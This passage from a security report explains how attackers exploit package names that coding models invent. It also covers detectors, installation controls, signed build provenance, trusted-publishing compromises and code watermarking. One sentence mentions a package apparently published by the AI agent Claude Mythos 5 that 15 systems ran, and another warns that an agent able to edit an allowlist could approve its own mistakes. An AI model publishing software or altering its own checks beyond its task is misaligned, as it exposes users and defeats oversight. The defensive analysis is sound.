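The missed cases include malicious packages under invented names and unrelated packages that happen to have the name. Schipper's example is `haystack`, which on PyPI is an old tool for searching a program's memory. A programmer building an application around a language model probably wants `haystack-ai`.

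Schipper also checked the 34 package names that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished program. The agents may therefore have invented no names that month, but a sample from one programmer is weak evidence about other users.

### A second layer of checks

Raj and Sahu built a detector that also examines packages the registry does have. It works in four steps:

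1. It extracts package names from the import statements and installation commands in a model's code.
2. It looks up each name on PyPI.
3. If the name is missing, it consults a list of 24 modules whose packages have different names, such as `cv2` and `opencv-python`.
4. If the package exists, a classifier looks for warning signs in its name and listing, such as having no GitHub link.

When the detector flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature. If that fails, a larger model takes over and also gets two attempts. Raj and Sahu tested the system on 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names:

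| Stage | Requests newly completed without a flag | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first attempt | 186 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second attempt | 28 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 76% |

Retrying at a higher temperature may not be the best choice, since models invented more package names at high temperatures in the study by Spracklen and colleagues. Retrying with a larger model helped in only 14 of 85 cases. The larger model often invented the same names as the smaller one, such as `pdfgenius` and `hyperfaiss`. Raj and Sahu suggest choosing the second model from a different family.

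The 76% is the share of requests on which the detector raised no final objection, so it is accurate only if the detector is right. Raj and Sahu report that half of the 179 flags concerned packages already on PyPI, which a simple lookup would have accepted. But `pil` accounts for 36 of those 90 flags, and `import PIL` is the correct way to load the image package Pillow. The list of exceptions includes Pillow, but the detector checks that list only when a name is missing from PyPI, and `pil` is on PyPI.

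If the detector consulted the list first, an attacker could register a package called `cv2` and have it accepted as a known module name. The existing order avoids this but causes false alarms for correct imports. Five other names in the results (`faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) are correct module names for well-known packages, and they add 18 flags. Up to 54 of the 90 flags could therefore come from correct code. Without those 54, the share of flags that a lookup would miss falls from half to 29%.

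The second layer is still worthwhile, because someone who sees `import tabula` may run `pip install tabula` and get the wrong package. It doesn't need machine learning, since a simple rule that checks whether a package lists a maintainer and a GitHub link did as well as the classifier. But an attacker could add a convincing link, and Raj and Sahu didn't test the detector on malicious packages with realistic listings.

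*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that uses similar information, including a package's age and number of releases. The detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so a company can block the most suspicious packages and send doubtful ones to a person. On 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, it raised ten flags that a registry lookup would have missed.

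All ten led back to two packages, each with a probability of about 0.30. Neither package was listed as malicious in the OSV database at the time, and Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either is malicious, so the result shows only that the detector flags additional packages. Unlike a database lookup, the detector can flag a package on its first day.

### Controls on installation

Programmers and registries can also restrict installation itself. The following comparison is based on how each control works, not on measured success rates:

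| Control | Invented name that an attacker has just registered | Malicious package that has existed for months | Malicious update to a trusted package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of package names | Stops it | Stops it unless someone has approved it | Doesn't stop it |
| Lockfile | Doesn't stop the first installation | Doesn't stop the first installation | Stops it until someone updates the lockfile |
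| Waiting period | Stops it if someone finds the malware in time | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if someone finds the malware in time |
| Sandboxed installation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Registry name-blocking | Stops it if the name is on the list | Only if the registry takes over the name | Doesn't stop it |

An allowlist names the packages a company has approved, and the installer blocks all others. It is the most direct defence against slopsquatting, because an invented name isn't on the list. Reviewers must approve packages carefully, however, because the attackers behind PromptMink gave theirs useful functions and persuasive descriptions, which might also convince a hurried reviewer. A coding agent must not be able to edit the list, or it could approve its own mistakes.

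A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency, including those that other packages bring in. It usually also contains a hash of each file, so the installer can detect a changed file. A project locked to an older version of color would not have received the altered 5.0.1 release automatically. But a lockfile also preserves a bad initial choice of package or version. A matching hash doesn't show who built the package either; signed build records are meant to show that.

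A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the past seven days. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware before most users install it. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was on PyPI for only about an hour, so even a one-day wait would have protected the 15 systems that ran it. A wait would not have stopped the PromptMink package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which had existed for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

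Sandboxed installation runs the installer in an isolated environment with no access keys and little or no network access. The script in the HalluSquatting experiment would have had no keys to steal there. The protection also has to continue when the program runs, because the nearly 800 malicious npm packages from August 2026 acted only when a program imported them. A programmer who installed one in a sandbox and then ran the program outside it would still have been exposed.

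Registries can protect all their users by blocking package names that models often invent. PyPI's rules already blocked more than half of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list. Blocking all 104 names on the corrected list for PyPI and npm would cover 42% of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data. The rest are spread over 2,178 other names, which are harder to block in advance but less rewarding for an attacker to register.

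## What can provenance tracking show?

Provenance is a checkable record of where code or a package came from and how it was built. Separate kinds of record cover where a package was built, which lines of a program a model wrote, and which training files influenced a model's output. PyPI and npm already publish the first kind, as signed build records, for many packages. Records of which code a model wrote are patchy, and outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's output to its training data.

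### How a signed build record works

Many projects build their packages on a service such as GitHub Actions, which follows a workflow, a file of instructions stored with the source code. SLSA, a specification now at version 1.2, recommends a format for recording such a build. Sigstore is a public service for signing the record, and the registries call the signed result an attestation. On PyPI, the process for a project that uses GitHub Actions is as follows:

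1. The maintainer registers a "trusted publisher", which means telling PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new signing key. The certificate expires within minutes, so the maintainer has no long-lived key for an attacker to steal.
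4. The workflow calculates a hash of the finished package and signs it. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log.
5. PyPI checks that the signature matches the file and that the signer is the registered publisher.
6. Anyone who downloads the package can repeat the check.

npm works similarly and adds the record automatically, but GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) notes an exception for packages built from private repositories.

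Provenance records vary in detail. The body of PyPI's own publish attestation is empty, because the signature alone shows which publisher sent which file. A full SLSA record also lists the build's settings, source code and dependencies. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* warns that a signature doesn't make the requested settings trustworthy, so whoever checks the record has to compare those settings with the project's usual ones.

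A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. The US Commerce Department's 2021 minimum requirements include each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting when AI agents hallucinate malicious packages* recommends SBOMs as one of several defences. A slopsquatted package would look like any other entry, so an SBOM helps mainly after someone has identified the malware, when a company can search its SBOMs for the package's name. SBOMs don't help with insecure patterns. An SBOM for the website with the `find_items` function would list the database library but not the function.

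### A valid record for a malicious package

Suppose an attacker registers `hyperfaiss`, one of the names models invented in Raj and Sahu's test. The attacker puts malware in a public GitHub repository and makes that repository's workflow the trusted publisher. GitHub builds the package, Sigstore signs the record and PyPI accepts it. Every check succeeds because the package did come from the attacker's repository.

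PyPI's *Security model* leaves users to decide whether to trust the source. It suggests a user could trust the first publisher seen for a package and watch for a change. This can expose a later takeover but not slopsquatting, because the first publisher of a slopsquatted package is the attacker.

The record does make it harder to pass off a package as a famous project's. Anyone can link to the project in a package's listing, but an attacker would have to control the project's repository or build process to get a signed record with its address. A programmer who knows where the real package comes from can therefore spot an impostor, but a coding agent might guess the address wrong, as most did with librepods.

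### Replaced files and missing records

If an attacker replaces a package file after the build, its hash no longer matches the signed one. A lockfile reveals the replacement only to people who had locked the original, but a signed record also protects someone installing the package for the first time.

An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can upload a new version from another computer. The registry calculates the hash from whatever it receives, so the hash is valid. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* describes such uploads, which had valid hashes but had not come from the project's build service. If earlier releases had attestations, a release without them is a warning sign. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users of Python's `pylock.toml` lockfile would have noticed such a release, because the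 file can store attestation data.

GitHub has added a similar check to its package firewall, which sits between coding agents or build services and the registries. GitHub (2026) opened it to enterprise customers as a public preview on 20 October. The firewall can check for releases with weaker attestations than earlier ones, enforce a waiting period, and look for malware alerts.

These comparisons only work for projects that already publish records. When PyPI introduced attestations in 2024, Sigstore found them in just over 5% of the top 360 projects. More projects have probably adopted them since, but a package that has never had a record isn't suspicious for that reason alone.

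Provenance records can also help after an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators used them to audit what attackers had done to Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition.

### Malware from the right repository

On 1 June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to the company's repositories without review. They then used Red Hat's own workflows to publish it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected npm packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week and all had valid build records.

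Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that the provenance records named the temporary branch (a separate line of development) from which the attackers had built the packages, but nobody checked it. npm had verified only the workflow's filename, which was the same on every branch. Accepting builds only from the main branch could have stopped this attack, since the attackers never changed that branch.

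An older draft of SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish packages but can't change the source repository. The Red Hat attackers could change it, so the system wasn't designed to stop them. Other projects have had the same problem. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes 42 compromised packages as the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another in September.

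PyPI advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as carefully as a password for uploading packages. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* instead recommends that critical libraries with a small, trusted team publish from a maintainer's own computer with strong authentication, which it calls the most secure option today. But npm creates build records only on supported build services, so libraries published this way would not have them.

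### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing. npm identified a trusted repository by its address (`owner/repository`). If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could often claim the old address. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm ignored the number until the repository had published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

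An attacker therefore had to find a package that its trusted repository had never published, and that repository's address had to be free. The attacker could then create a repository at that address, with a workflow file of the right name, and publish a new version of someone else's package. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom carried out the full attack on its own test package and found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together, these packages had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average.

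The hijacked release would have had a valid build record showing the address the maintainer had registered, so a user who checked only the address would have found nothing wrong. If earlier releases had no records, the malicious one might have looked more trustworthy.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had done the same for configurations already used to publish. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

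Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more dangerous because the agents install so much software. It estimates that they install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's computer, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from Bloom's own monitoring of dozens of organisations, which may not be typical.

### Which lines did a model write?

Every Git commit has fields for its author and committer, and programmers or agents can add a line naming a model as co-author. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that the author and committer fields are only text, so anyone who can write to the repository can enter any name. GitHub now also records which signed-in account uploaded each commit. This makes it harder to impersonate a colleague, but it doesn't reveal code pasted from a chatbot, because the programmer uploads that code from their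 own account. Co-author lines are easily lost, for example when someone combines several commits and rewrites the message. Vibe Security Radar misses many cases because such traces are missing.

A coding tool can keep a more precise log of the lines it inserts, as the tool in Baumann and colleagues' study did. If someone copies a function into another project, the log doesn't cover the copy. It also doesn't show who wrote a line that a model drafted and a programmer then changed.

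A watermark puts the evidence in the code itself. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones at each step, and the model slightly favours green. Someone who knows the rule can later count the green tokens. If half the possible tokens are green, the test score for g green tokens out of T is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

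With 260 green tokens out of 400, z is 6, which would happen by chance only about once in a billion texts. The same proportion in a shorter text, 26 out of 40, gives a z of only 1.9, which chance would produce a few per cent of the time. Code is hard to watermark because its grammar often leaves only one sensible next token, so a short function has few places where a green token can be chosen over another. Renaming variables or reformatting the file can remove much of the remaining signal. People who run an open model themselves can also switch the watermark off.

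Reliable labels would be useful when researchers discover that one model often makes a particular mistake. Suppose a company has 5,000 functions that open files. One model wrote 1,000 of them and left out a path check in 20% of those, while 5% of the other 4,000 have the same flaw. Each group contains 200 flawed functions, so if the company reviews that model's code first, it finds half the flaws after reading a fifth of the functions. It would still have to review the rest, because different models share many habits, as Kordonsky and colleagues found, and people make the same mistakes.

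If a static analyser can detect a flaw, a company can scan all its code, and provenance labels add little. Labels are most useful when code lacks a necessary check and an analyser can't detect the omission. For this purpose, a label needs to include the model's version, since a newer version may produce different flaws. Public labels would also save an attacker from guessing which model wrote a program.

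### Matching output to public code

GitHub's code referencing feature for Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, it shows the user where the code appears and under what licence. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the code from that file, or that the file was in its training data. It also doesn't show whether the code is secure. A tool could check whether someone later fixed a vulnerability in the matching file and, if so, warn the user about it.

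Text matching fails when the model writes the same flaw in different words:

```python
def search_notes(db, user, title):
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM notes WHERE author = '{user}' AND title = '{title}'"
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

`search_notes` has the same SQL injection flaw as the first version of `find_items` but shares little of its text. A looser search might connect the two, but it would also match the safe version of `find_items`, which is closer in wording to the unsafe version than `search_notes` is. Similar text is therefore a poor guide to whether two functions share a flaw.

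Developers can also use matching before training. Jahanshahi and Mockus identified old versions of files that programmers had later repaired, which developers could replace with the repaired versions. But Git gives a file a new identifier if even one space changes, so the method misses slightly altered copies. It also misses flaws that nobody has repaired. Filtering by known fixes could therefore make a model less likely to repeat particular vulnerabilities, but it would leave most insecure patterns in the data.

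### What the law requires

The main law on these records is the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 for hardware and software sold in its market. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

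Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, take care when choosing third-party components, and keep an SBOM. They don't have to publish the SBOM, and it needs to cover only top-level dependencies, the ones the product uses directly. A malicious package pulled in by another package could therefore be missing from an SBOM that meets the minimum.

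The Act doesn't require manufacturers to label code that a model wrote or to keep SLSA records. A company that ships a vulnerable function has the same duties whether a programmer or a model wrote it. In the United States, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends that producers keep provenance data for the components of each release, but the framework is not law.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The official template covers the main datasets and websites, not individual files, so the summary can't show whether a model trained on a particular vulnerable file.
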